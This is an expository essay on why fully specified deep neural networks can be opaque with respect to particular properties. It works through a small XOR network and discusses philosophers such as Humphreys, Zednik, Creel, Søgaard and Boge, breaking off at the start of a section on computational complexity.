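# The black-box problem in deep neural networks: how a fully specified system can be opaque with respect to a property

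## What is known about a trained network, and what is not

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the kind of arithmetic, but most of the numbers in it come from training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. People commonly call these networks black boxes, although anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every number in it and repeat every step from input to output exactly. The black-box problem is that this person still does not know what the intermediate numbers stand for, which of them brought about a given answer, or whether the network has some property that matters, such as a reliance on a loan applicant's postcode.

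Engineers first used the phrase "black box" for a different problem, in which the contents of the system were hidden. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described an engineer who is given a sealed box and must infer its contents by applying voltages to its input terminals and observing the output. Sometimes there was a real sealed box, as when a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby argued that the engineer can only ever have a record of inputs and outputs and whatever he can extract by rearranging it, which is not enough to determine how the parts inside are connected. In *A General Black Box Theory* (1963), the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge gave the relation between input and output a general mathematical form, and called his own theory superficial because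 it ignored the structure of the box.

The bomb-sight was opaque because of its casing, and opening it would have removed much of the ignorance. A trained network has no such casing. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Eamon Duede (2022) grants that these networks are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, since all their weights can be inspected, even when there are billions. But he adds that the resulting formula generally has no interpretation that would let a person understand how its parts contribute to the output.

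### A network small enough to read

In a very small network, having the numbers and understanding them come to the same thing. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, print one that they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Call it network A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it works as follows:

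h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0)

h2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Here h1 and h2 are hidden units, small calculations whose results go on to later units and never leave the network. A weight is a number that multiplies a signal on its way from one unit to another. Network A has a weight of 1 on each of the four connections from the inputs to the hidden units, and weights of 1 and −2 on the two connections to the output. The −1 inside h2 is a bias, a constant that the unit adds whatever the input. The function max(z, 0) leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero; its name is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. (The textbook version applies a ReLU to the output as well, which makes no difference on these inputs.)

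The values that h1 and h2 take on a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Together h1 and h2 make up a layer, and their two activations are that layer's intermediate representation of the input. With two on/off inputs, there are only four cases to compute.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
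| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second gives 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on. This short explanation is correct for every input.

The network needs a hidden layer because a single perceptron, the simplest kind of unit, cannot compute XOR, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. A perceptron outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct output is 0 on (0, 0), which requires b ≤ 0, and 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which requires w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 on (1, 1), where the correct output is 0.

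Network A gets around the obstacle by changing how the input is represented. Jurafsky and Martin point out that its hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, which allows a straight line to separate the cases. Because the two inputs share a point, nobody who saw only the hidden layer's activations could tell which input had been on. Anyone can establish this fact about the network's internals by looking at the table.

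Jurafsky and Martin stipulated these weights, but real networks acquire theirs by training. Suppose the last weight in network A, v, were −1 instead of the correct −2. The outputs would be 0, 1, 1, 1, with an error on the final case. A loss function turns such errors into a single number, for example the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 + v and the right answer is 0, so the loss is (2 + v)², and its slope at v = −1 is 2. Training moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, v goes to −1.2, where the slope is 1.6, then to −1.36, and so on towards −2. The other three inputs don't change v, because h2 is zero on all of them. In a real run, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights together, and all of them move at each step.

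The weight settles at −2 because the error is zero there. Nothing in this arithmetic involves the idea "both inputs are on". A person later interprets h2 as a detector for the pair, and in this case the interpretation happens to be correct.

### Reaching into the network

That reading is a claim about causes, and we can test it by holding h2 at zero for every input and running the network again. The outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) change from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the output for (1, 1) is now wrong, and it equals the number of inputs that are on, as the explanation predicts. Researchers call this kind of test, in which they set an activation to a chosen value and see how the output changes, an intervention.

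Instead of setting the unit to zero, an experimenter can copy in its value from another run. If the experimenter copies h2 = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The unit subtracts two, as it should, but the intact network never outputs −1, and none of the four inputs produces the activation pair (1, 1). Interventions can push a network into states it would not reach by itself, and its behavior in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

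Observing activations without changing them carries a different risk, which is that they may contain information the network does not use to compute its output. For example, a network could have a spare hidden unit, max(x1 − x2, 0), whose connection to the output has a weight of zero. Its activation would be 1 exactly when only the first input is on, so an observer could learn from it what the other two units have lost. Yet changing that activation would not alter any output.

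Knowing a network's input-output behaviour is different from knowing its internal causal chain. Input-output behaviour is which output the network gives for each input. The internal causal chain is the sequence of intermediate states that would change the output if altered, described at a level that explains the output. Both are fully known for network A, although another network could produce the same outputs through a different causal chain.

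### From two hidden units to billions of weights

A unit in a very large network still does simple arithmetic. It multiplies, adds and applies a ReLU or a similar function. But a complete table of the network's inputs and outputs becomes too large to write out. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots has 784 on/off inputs and about 10^236 possible cases, so people know the network's behaviour mostly from the inputs that somebody has tried.

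Short descriptions of the units are also lost in a large network. h1 is easy to recognise as a count because it adds two inputs with equal weights. A unit that adds several thousand activations, with weights such as 0.0173 and −0.2206, has an equally exact formula, but there may be no phrase that describes what it computes, and the same is true of the units that supply those activations. Experimenters can still intervene, and each intervention may take little compute, but they have to know where to make it. Two hidden units allow three different deletions (either one, or both), and a hundred allow about 10^30.

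Reading a billion weights at one per second would take nearly 32 years. The reader would then have seen the value of every weight but learned little about what the weights do together.

Size alone does not make a system opaque in this way. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1977 to prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program checked 1,834 graphs, which took over a month of computing, and nobody has yet gone through the proof without a machine. Still, Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was considering and how far it had got, because it checked each case the way they would have.

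Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to classify graphs as four-colourable or not, and that has never yet been wrong. An observer might know which graph the network is processing but could not, in general, explain how it reaches its answer. The weights are accessible to the observer only in what they call a "numerically trivial sense". They locate the difficulty in the trained network rather than the training procedure, which is well understood and which students in a first course often program themselves. The thought experiment supports a claim about what people can generally do with such networks, but it does not show that nobody could ever find the rule inside a particular one.

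Much of the present interest in the problem concerns language models, networks trained to predict how a text continues. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The standard design for large models is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of their textbook, describe as processing text from left to right. LUMS's workshop slides, *How a Transformer Computes the Next Token* (2026), explain that each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every block of layers adds its results. Within a block, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), the attention layer can move information from one token's stream into another's, while the feedforward layer, which is similar to the hidden layer in network A but much larger, processes one token at a time. The model uses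 the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training follows the same principle as before, with a loss that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Because all the blocks add to the same running vector, its numbers at any point mix all the earlier contributions, without labels showing where each part came from.

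### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people call algorithms opaque, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides the system to protect itself or to deceive. The second is a lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions, one for each weight, and human reasoning, in which people handle a few items at a time and expect each to mean something.

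Network A would be opaque in the first way if its owner kept the weights private, and in the second way to a reader who did not know the function max. It is too small to be opaque in the third way. A large commercial language model can easily be opaque to the public in all three ways at once. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, and a course of study would remedy the lack of training. The company's own engineers still face the mismatch, even though they already have the weights and the training.

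Burrell drew the distinctions because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts, she held that different forms of opacity call for different remedies. *The What, the Why, and the How* expresses hope that systems able to explain themselves could relieve the second and third forms. That seems too optimistic for the third, because an explanation that a layman can follow may still describe the network incorrectly.

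The line between lack of training and mismatch is also less sharp than the list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects that "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for human practical limits, and points to the number of units, weights and connections. It also argues that such systems will often be opaque in principle, because they have determined part of their own program and perhaps nobody knows which parts come from the designers and which from the data. That argument is doubtful as it stands, because training could have produced the weights of network A, and anyone could still read them. Training does remove the assurance that somebody designed the parts to be readable.

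*Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, calls the third form "cognitive mismatch" and sets the other two aside. The puzzle about fully specified networks also concerns only the third form. It arises when a specialist has the weights but cannot, with the time and tools available, use them to establish some property of the network.

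## Conceptual analysis: opaque to whom, and about what

Most philosophical writing on opaque computers starts from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. He had in mind computer simulations in fields such as high-energy physics and molecular biology, where a machine carries out far more steps than a scientist could follow. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes the definition from a 2009 paper by Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could not come to know them all.

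An element is a step or part of the process, and it is relevant if someone would have to know it to explain the result. When network A receives (1, 1), the fact that h2 equals 1 is relevant because it explains why the output is 0 and not 2. The file's location on the disk is irrelevant.

The first part of the definition is easy to satisfy. Network A is opaque to everybody who has never looked at it, even though they could work it out by hand in a few minutes. The second part sounds much stronger, but how strong it is depends largely on what "could not" means. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) interprets it in terms of practical limits on people's time, money and computing power. Greif likewise ties it to real-world constraints that a particular knower cannot realistically get around. On this reading, a process can stop being essentially opaque when somebody buys a faster machine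 or thinks of a better method. That makes "essentially" an odd word to use, but this is the reading that matters in practice.

A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates the idea as "Humphreys opacity" and adds a time limit. A process is opaque in this sense if the decision-maker cannot survey the steps between a known input and a known, useful output in time for the decision. The post leaves open whether the obstacle is physical or surveying the steps would just not be worthwhile.

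### Relevant to which question

Humphreys did not say what makes an element relevant. Zednik argues that it depends on who is asking and what they want explained. Someone could explain the same step in a computer by the magnetisation of a hardware register, a string of binary digits, or the goal that the string represents. Zednik considers all three explanations legitimate, but they are not equally useful to everyone.

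His example is a network that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. The bank teller has to know what to enter under income, date of birth and home address, and which output to pass on to the back office. The engineer who maintains the network needs to know the variables between input and output. A regulator's examiner has to find out whether the network breaks discrimination or data privacy laws. The applicant never uses the system but is subject to the decision.

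Zednik sorts their questions using David Marr's 1982 proposal that a full account of a visual system must explain what it computes and why, how it does so, and which physical parts carry out the computation. Zednik turns this into "what", "why", "how" and "where" questions. For the loan network, the "what" question is which scores go with which applicants, and the "why" question is what about borrowers makes those scores sensible. The "how" question is about the intermediate representations, and the "where" question is which parts of the machine do the work. A complete list of weights is a poor answer to any of these. Zednik points out that networks often learn abstract representations that do not correspond neatly to single weights, and that these representations are more useful for explaining behaviour.

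Asking for *all* the relevant elements is a problem because someone who does not understand a network cannot list what they are missing, so they can't tell when the list is complete. The problem largely disappears if the question is about a specific property. For example, "Does the decision ever depend on the applicant's postcode?" has an answer, and we can check whether a given person can reach it.

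This suggests defining a system as opaque to a person with respect to a property if that person, with the means and time available, cannot establish from the specification whether the system has the property, or how it comes to have it. Whether a system is opaque may therefore change with the system, the person, the means, the time or the property. Unlike the first part of Humphreys's definition, this one does not count a network as opaque merely because nobody has examined it, nor does it require the person's inability to follow from human nature, as the second part does.

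The word "establish" matters too. Even if explanations should suit the person who asks, satisfying that person does not make a system transparent, because she may be satisfied by a false explanation. A refused applicant may understand and accept that her income was too low when the network in fact responded to her address. The network is then as opaque to her as it was before she received the explanation.

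### One network, five properties

Suppose the bank's network has 40 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 units each, and one output. It then has 520,500 weights, not counting biases. An engineer has the complete file, a laptop, the records of past applicants, and one afternoon.

An engineer with a laptop can compute the network's output on one input in well under a second. An equally skilled engineer with a pencil, at ten seconds per multiplication, would need two months without sleep. With respect to this property, the network is transparent to the first engineer and opaque to the second only because their tools differ.

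**The outputs over a whole range.** The engineer wants to know whether two applicants who differ only in their postcode always get the same decision. She can test pairs of such applicants, and a single pair with different decisions would show that they don't. But if a million pairs agree, she still does not know, because with ten possible values for each input there are 10^40 possible applicants. So it may be easy to show that a network has a flaw but very hard to show that it doesn't. Sometimes she can get the answer without testing pairs. If all 500 weights leading out of the postcode input were zero, she could tell from the file that postcode never affects the decision, but training has no particular tendency to produce such zeros.

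**What a hidden unit encodes.** She picks a unit in the second layer and finds that the applicants for whom it is most active are young people who rent flats in one town. Her hypotheses are that the unit encodes youth, renting, the town, or a short credit history, which these applicants also have in common. New test cases could separate some of these. The unit might also respond to several unrelated things at once, since networks can store more features than they have units (superposition).

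To find which causes produced an answer, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, the engineer can set each of the network's 1,500 hidden units to zero in turn and see which deletions reverse it. This is quick, but it can miss real causes. Suppose two units each add 6 to the risk score, nothing else contributes, and the bank refuses anyone above 5. Deleting either unit leaves the score at 6, so neither appears to matter, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The laptop could also test all 1,124,250 pairs of units, but not all the larger sets. Even a correct list of unit numbers is not yet the sort of explanation the applicant asked for.

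The file does not record how training produced the final weights. If the last weight of network A had started at −3 instead of −1, it would still have ended at −2, and the finished file would have been the same, so no method can recover the starting weight from the file. The engineer would need other records, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

"Is this network a black box?" is therefore not a good question to ask her, because the answer depends on which property is meant and how long she has. She can determine some properties in an afternoon, others would take her a month, and others she could never determine from this file alone.

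### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), considers only what skilled people with full access still fail to know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the data.

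Her examples show why somebody might need one kind of transparency and have little use for the others. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. If a neural network does the sorting, they need functional transparency to know what rule it uses to discard the rest. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. They knew what the packages were meant to compute but lacked structural transparency. Scientists who fly telescopes under balloons need run transparency, because cosmic rays flip bits in the telescopes' memory during a run, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal these errors.

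Creel claims that the three forms of transparency are independent and that any of them can exist without the others. A person can clearly know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out, since different programs can implement the same algorithm. A person may also have a complete log of a run and know neither. Creel's claim is less convincing when it implies that someone could have structural transparency without knowing the algorithm. She defines structural transparency as understanding how the code as written brings about the program's result, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand that without having some idea of the algorithm. She does show that someone can inspect each line or function of a program and still not know what the whole is doing. Inspecting the parts gives a weaker kind of structural knowledge than her definition requires, but it is the kind that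 people with a network's weights have.

### Why stepping through every calculation is not enough

Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a computation too fast for people to follow would become transparent if somebody could slow it down and examine each step. Creel rejects this, and her argument is central to the black-box problem.

Speed alone does not make a computation opaque, since even a trivial program runs too fast to watch, and its log can be read afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking every step of a long computation may take more than a lifetime. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton therefore proposed that, for a model to be transparent, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and go through the calculation in a reasonable time.

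Even with enough time, going through a calculation connects only one input to one output. Some paths through a program are very short, such as one that immediately prints an error message, and nobody would call a program transparent because they had followed such a path. Following every path could mean working through infinitely many inputs, and a person would already need a map of how the parts fit together to know that no path was left out. The understanding therefore has to come from the map. In a deep network, the map helps little because it shows thousands of tiny units that all do nearly the same thing. Creel concludes that, at least in a smaller network, a person could trace every unit's response to an image and predict the classification, yet still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed.

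The point holds even for network A. A clerk who follows the instructions for the input (1, 1) computes 2, then 1, then 2 − 2 = 0. Eight of the sixteen ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible inputs give 0 here, so after one faultless trace the clerk cannot tell which of the eight the network computes. After four traces the clerk has the full table, but may still not have noticed that h1 is a count and that h2 corrects it. The table is nearly as good as the explanation for a network this small, but nobody will ever have a full table for the bank's network.

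Creel also criticises an alternative by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who study climate models. They hold that we understand a model when we can say how much each component contributes to its successes and failures. Creel compares this to Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, which relies mostly on a strong economy to predict that the party in power will win. The component responsible for the model's success was obvious, but political scientists still wanted to know why the economy had this effect. Likewise, a list of the hidden units that matter does not explain why they have the effect they do.

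Creel describes opacity as not knowing *which* algorithm a network has learned. This suggests that there is a reasonably short rule to know, an assumption that deserves more suspicion than it gets. There may be such a rule, but Humphreys also described processes in which so many parts act at once that no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. If a trained network is like that, the engineer is not missing any rule, and the weights are the shortest account there is. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a short rule exists, and failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

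### Where the opacity comes from

Deep networks differ in several ways from programs that people find easy to read, and writers have blamed each difference for the networks' opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tries to determine which of these differences are sufficient to make a network opaque. He first separates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters.

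To test whether a characteristic makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and asks whether the model has become opaque. He notes that the reverse test, removing the characteristic from an opaque network to see if it becomes transparent, fails if the opacity has two sources. A book may be hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

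He considers two transparent models. One is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier. To judge film reviews, for example, such a classifier stores how often each word occurred in positive and negative reviews, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new review.

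| Characteristic | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs not proportional to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on one small batch after another | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

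Continuity does not explain opacity, since Naive Bayes also works with continuous numbers. Nonlinearity does not explain it either. The tree with the coloured shapes is nonlinear (it computes exclusive or with one input reversed, which a perceptron cannot do), yet a child could follow it. Søgaard adds that a ReLU is no stranger than a tax that starts above a certain income. Instrumentality also fails to explain opacity, because scientists routinely combine variables into new ones, and a small tree would stay readable if one of its questions concerned mass, computed from volume and density.

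Size is different. A short review may contain four favourable words and two unfavourable ones, and "these four outweigh those two" is an explanation. As reviews get longer, there are soon more words that count than anyone can keep in mind. A tree with a million nested conditions is also too large to keep in mind. Neither model becomes training-opaque, though, because each stored number is still a simple statistic that anyone could recompute from the data.

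Incrementality has the opposite effect. Even in a network with two parameters, the final values may depend on thousands of examples, presented in an order that nobody recorded. But Søgaard argues that this has no bearing on inference-opacity. Networks start from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that one network would start with exactly the weights that another reached by training. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally easy or hard to understand, although one of them had never learned anything.

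Søgaard considers the objection that the characteristics may cause opacity only in combination. He replies that other kinds of model combine several of them and remain readable while small, and that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque. He proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist, but admits he has not proved that size is the only source of opacity.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the test is coarser than it looks, because it gives each model a single verdict. No one could keep in mind everything that affects how a Naive Bayes classifier with a million-word vocabulary rates a long review. But anyone can find out whether the word "dull" counts for or against a film by looking up one pair of numbers, and the answer holds for every review. Network A has only two hidden units, yet there is no such answer for its input x1. Switching on x1 raises the output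 from 0 to 1 if x2 is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is on. In a network with 40 inputs, the effect of one input may depend on all the other 39.

Size alone makes a model opaque with respect to some properties, such as the complete reasons for one verdict. The inputs must also interact for the model to be opaque with respect to the role of a single input. John Zerilli had something like this in mind when he separated models that a person can take in all at once from those that can only be inspected piece by piece, using linearity as the test for the second group. Søgaard rejects the distinction because a small nonlinear tree is easy to understand. That is a fair objection to Zerilli's test, but it doesn't show that a huge linear model and a huge deep network are opaque in the same respects.

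### Parameters without assigned meanings

Søgaard's treatment of instrumentality conflicts with that of Florian Boge, another philosopher of science. Boge compares a neural network with the equation for a damped oscillation, whose symbols stand for the displacement of a weight on a spring, friction and frequency. To apply the equation to the concentration of a chemical, somebody has to give the symbols new meanings. The weights and biases of a trained network have no meanings to begin with, because they are just whatever numbers made the error small. According to Boge, all the meaning in such a model comes from how people conceive of its inputs and outputs. He gives the example of a small network for exclusive or, of the same form as network A, whose outputs have nothing to do with logic until somebody decides that 0 and 1 stand for false and true.

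A referee objected that researchers can often associate particular units with features of an image, such as edges or hues. The referee suggested that a trained network might have developed an internal model of the patterns in its data, which people could learn from. Boge replied that models are tools that thinking agents use, and doubted that networks are such agents. In his view, the internal model exists only if scientists construct it by interpreting the network, and otherwise talk of it is metaphorical.

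This reply may well be right about the word "model", but the referee's point does not depend on that word. Whether or not anyone assigned a meaning to h2, it is 1 exactly when both inputs are on, and holding it at zero makes the output on (1, 1) wrong. People can discover these facts about the network. There are no labels to read because the designers assigned no meanings, but it does not follow that there is nothing to find. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) distinguishes the worry that a network's structure is very hard to interpret from the worse worry that some of it, such as the weights, may mean nothing at all. Boge's argument supports the first worry much better than the second.

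Boge also distinguishes two things one may fail to know about a network. Greif summarises them as how a model operates and what it represents. In Boge's own account, the first concerns how a network changes in response to data, and the second concerns what it has picked up from the data. He argues that researchers can investigate either without investigating the other. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information hidden layers carried about the input and the desired output during training, without considering what the data meant. (Others later found that the result depended heavily on the kind of nonlinearity in the network.) In 2018 Chang and colleagues studied what a network had learned from simulated particle collisions, without examining its weights. They removed all the information about one physical quantity from the data and measured how much worse the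 network became at recognising a hypothetical new particle. In one version of the task, removing the particle's mass was enough to ruin performance. In another, performance remained partly intact until they also removed a quantity describing the angles at which particles flew off.

The collision study shows how much one can learn about a network from the outside, but it also has a limit, which Boge recognises. The physicists knew which quantities to remove because they had written the simulation. When a network has learned a pattern that nobody has a name for, researchers have no such list of candidates to go through.

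### How training produces the weights

Boge and Søgaard both describe a kind of opacity about training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define learning opacity more broadly, as a lack of understanding of how the weights change over time and of the phenomena that appear as they change. Søgaard asked how particular data led to particular parameters. Stein and Raidl also ask why training slows down or speeds up, what sort of solution it reaches, and why it sometimes produces results that surprise its designers. One such result is "grokking", in which a network does well on new examples only long after it has mastered its training examples.

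They treat training as a dynamical system, a state that changes by a fixed rule. The state is the list of weights, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the training data are the surroundings. They then name three properties that make such systems hard to understand in the natural sciences, all of which training shares: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings.

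A network with two weights illustrates what Stein and Raidl mean. Suppose it multiplies its input by w1 and the result by w2, and the right output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is then (w1·w2 − 1)². If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step at first increases them by about a fifth, and they end up near 1 and 1. If both start at −0.01, they move the other way and end up near −1 and −1. The starting points are almost the same, but the finished networks have opposite weights, although they compute the same thing. If both weights start at exactly 0, they stay there, like a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, which is Stein and Raidl's illustration of sensitivity. There is also feedback, because the size of each step in w1 depends on the current value of w2, and vice versa. A different right answer in the data would also have led to different weights.

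Anyone can understand this example completely, so the three properties are not sufficient for learning opacity. Stein and Raidl claim only that they contribute to it. As with inference, something else is needed, and the obvious candidate is scale.

Stein and Raidl also suggest that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, since removing these properties would mean changing how networks learn. But even if a network cannot be trained without feedback, people may still be able to understand systems that have it. Meteorologists understand a good deal about the atmosphere, mostly at the level of fronts and pressure systems, though they cannot remove its feedback. Stein and Raidl do establish that better record-keeping would not be enough, because training can be fully specified and still opaque with respect to a particular property. For example, an engineer who had saved the initial weights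 and the order of every batch could repeat the whole run and still not know why the network suddenly improved halfway through.

### Is any large program equally opaque?

Arguably, none of this is special to neural networks. Climate models are a favourite example. They grow over decades, and programmers keep them working with what Lenhard and Winsberg call kludges, local repairs that are not motivated by theory and that make it hard to say what the model as a whole is doing. The errors in the cosmology packages went unnoticed even though people had written every line. Søgaard concludes that there is nothing unique about the opacity of deep networks.

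Ordinary programs can also be opaque, but whether they are equally opaque again depends on the property. Nobody may know which part of a climate model causes an error in its rainfall, but the variable for ocean surface temperature has a name, and somebody put it there for a purpose. Apart from the kludges, the people who maintain such a program mostly know what its parts stand for. With a trained network, people usually do not know even what the parts stand for.

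Greif describes an argument that all computer models, however simple, are opaque if understanding a model requires seeing how its elements correspond to the world. A computer can imitate practically any other machine with the same few elementary operations, so those operations do not resemble what they model in the way that parts of a scale model resemble parts of a ship. There is also no fixed correspondence between operations and processes, since the same operations can make up quite different processes and the same process can be built from different operations.

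This correctly explains why nobody can read meanings off elementary operations, including additions and ReLUs. But if it also explained the black-box problem, Network A would be opaque too, since it consists of the same universal operations. Of the properties discussed so far, Network A is opaque only with respect to its history. Greif accepts that a higher-level interpretation can supply the missing correspondence. It remains an open question why this is easy for some systems and so hard for others. Universality can't explain the difference, because all of these systems share it.

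### Is the opacity only in the knower?

The other objection is that a definition referring to a person is no longer about the network. Facchini and Termine come close to this objection in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*. They criticise a "received view" in computer science that decision trees are by nature transparent and deep networks opaque. They argue that what people mean by calling a system opaque depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities, and that the same system may be transparent in one setting and opaque in another.

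Some neuroscientists who study vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than systems of explicit rules, because networks show how something built a little like a brain could carry out visual tasks. A biologist who wants to know how certain mutations cause a disease will find a decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the mechanism.

But these examples concern opacity about the phenomenon, not the model. The biologist can read the decision tree but does not understand the disease. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity and define it as a system's failure to provide enough information about the phenomenon it models. Sullivan (2022) similarly argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through such models is a lack of evidence connecting model and phenomenon, not the complexity of the model. If x1 and x2 were two symptoms and the output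 of network A were a diagnosis, we would know exactly how the network reaches the diagnosis, but we could not learn from its weights why the disease goes with one symptom and never with both.

Two other forms in their taxonomy do concern the system. Access opacity is difficulty finding out how the system is built and how it works. Semantic opacity is difficulty assigning meaning to the information it stores or the steps by which it uses that information. They object, fairly, that Creel's scheme leaves out the quality and format of what a system has learned, since the question of what a hidden unit encodes has no obvious place among her three forms.

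Opacity seems to depend on both the knower and the system, just as whether someone can reach a book depends on both their height and the height of the shelf. If the person, the means and the time stay fixed but the bank's network replaces network A, the engineer can no longer say what every unit does. The difference must come from the networks, because nothing else has changed. Greif's formulation, that opacity holds between concrete knowers and concrete processes in concrete circumstances, is compatible with this.

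The knower does not have to be human either. Greif notes that Humphreys considered forms of computer-based science that artificial systems could follow but people could not. A network might then be opaque to every engineer but transparent to another machine. Whether this would help the engineers depends on what information they could get from the machine and whether they could check it.

Søgaard raises the related question of what we are comparing networks with. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses a new patient who also has them. The eyebrows may have influenced her without her knowing it, and neither she nor anyone else can go back over the calculation. An engineer can inspect every number in a network's calculation, change the eyebrows in the picture and run the network again. We are therefore much better placed to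 understand the network than the doctor, and much of the frustration comes from how often this advantage fails to produce an answer.

Because the definition mentions means and time, a claim that a network is opaque in some respect may stop being true when somebody invents a better method. To establish that it will remain true, one would have to show that every possible method must take too long, not just that the methods tried so far have failed.

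## Mathematical proofs: properties that are costly to derive from known weights

Computational complexity theory studies how much work a problem requires from any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Its results about neural networks assume that every weight is known, so they apply directly to the engineer with the complete file. They show that some questions about that file may be infeasible to answer even when others take little computation.

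Suppose the two inputs of network A can take any value between 0 and 1. Finding the output for one pair, such as 0.3 and 0.9, takes a single forward pass, which is one run of the calculation from input to output. For this pair, h1 = 1.2, h2 = 0.2 and the output is 0.8. But testing pairs one by one can't rule out an output above 1, because there are infinitely many pairs.

We can prove that network A's output never exceeds 1 by considering which units are on. A ReLU unit either passes its number along (on) or gives zero (off), and once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula. In network A, h1 always equals the sum of the inputs, s. If h2 is off, then s is at most 1 and the output is s. If h2 is on, then s is above 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is below 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

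A network with k ReLU units has up to 2^k on-off patterns. A computer can quickly check whether a property holds for each pattern, but 300 units allow about 2×10^90 patterns, and checking a billion per second would take more than 10^73 years. Because the check would eventually finish, the question of whether the network has the property is decidable in principle, even though the calculation may be infeasible. Alan Turing's halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) is different, because no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

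A large number of patterns does not by itself prove that the question is hard, because many patterns may never occur and a clever method may rule out billions of them at once. We need a different kind of argument to show that no method can answer the question easily.

### What NP-completeness means

If some input pushes a network's output past a limit, anyone who finds that input can prove the limit is exceeded by sharing it, because others can run the network on it. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs like this that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of on-off patterns, by contrast, doubles with every added unit.

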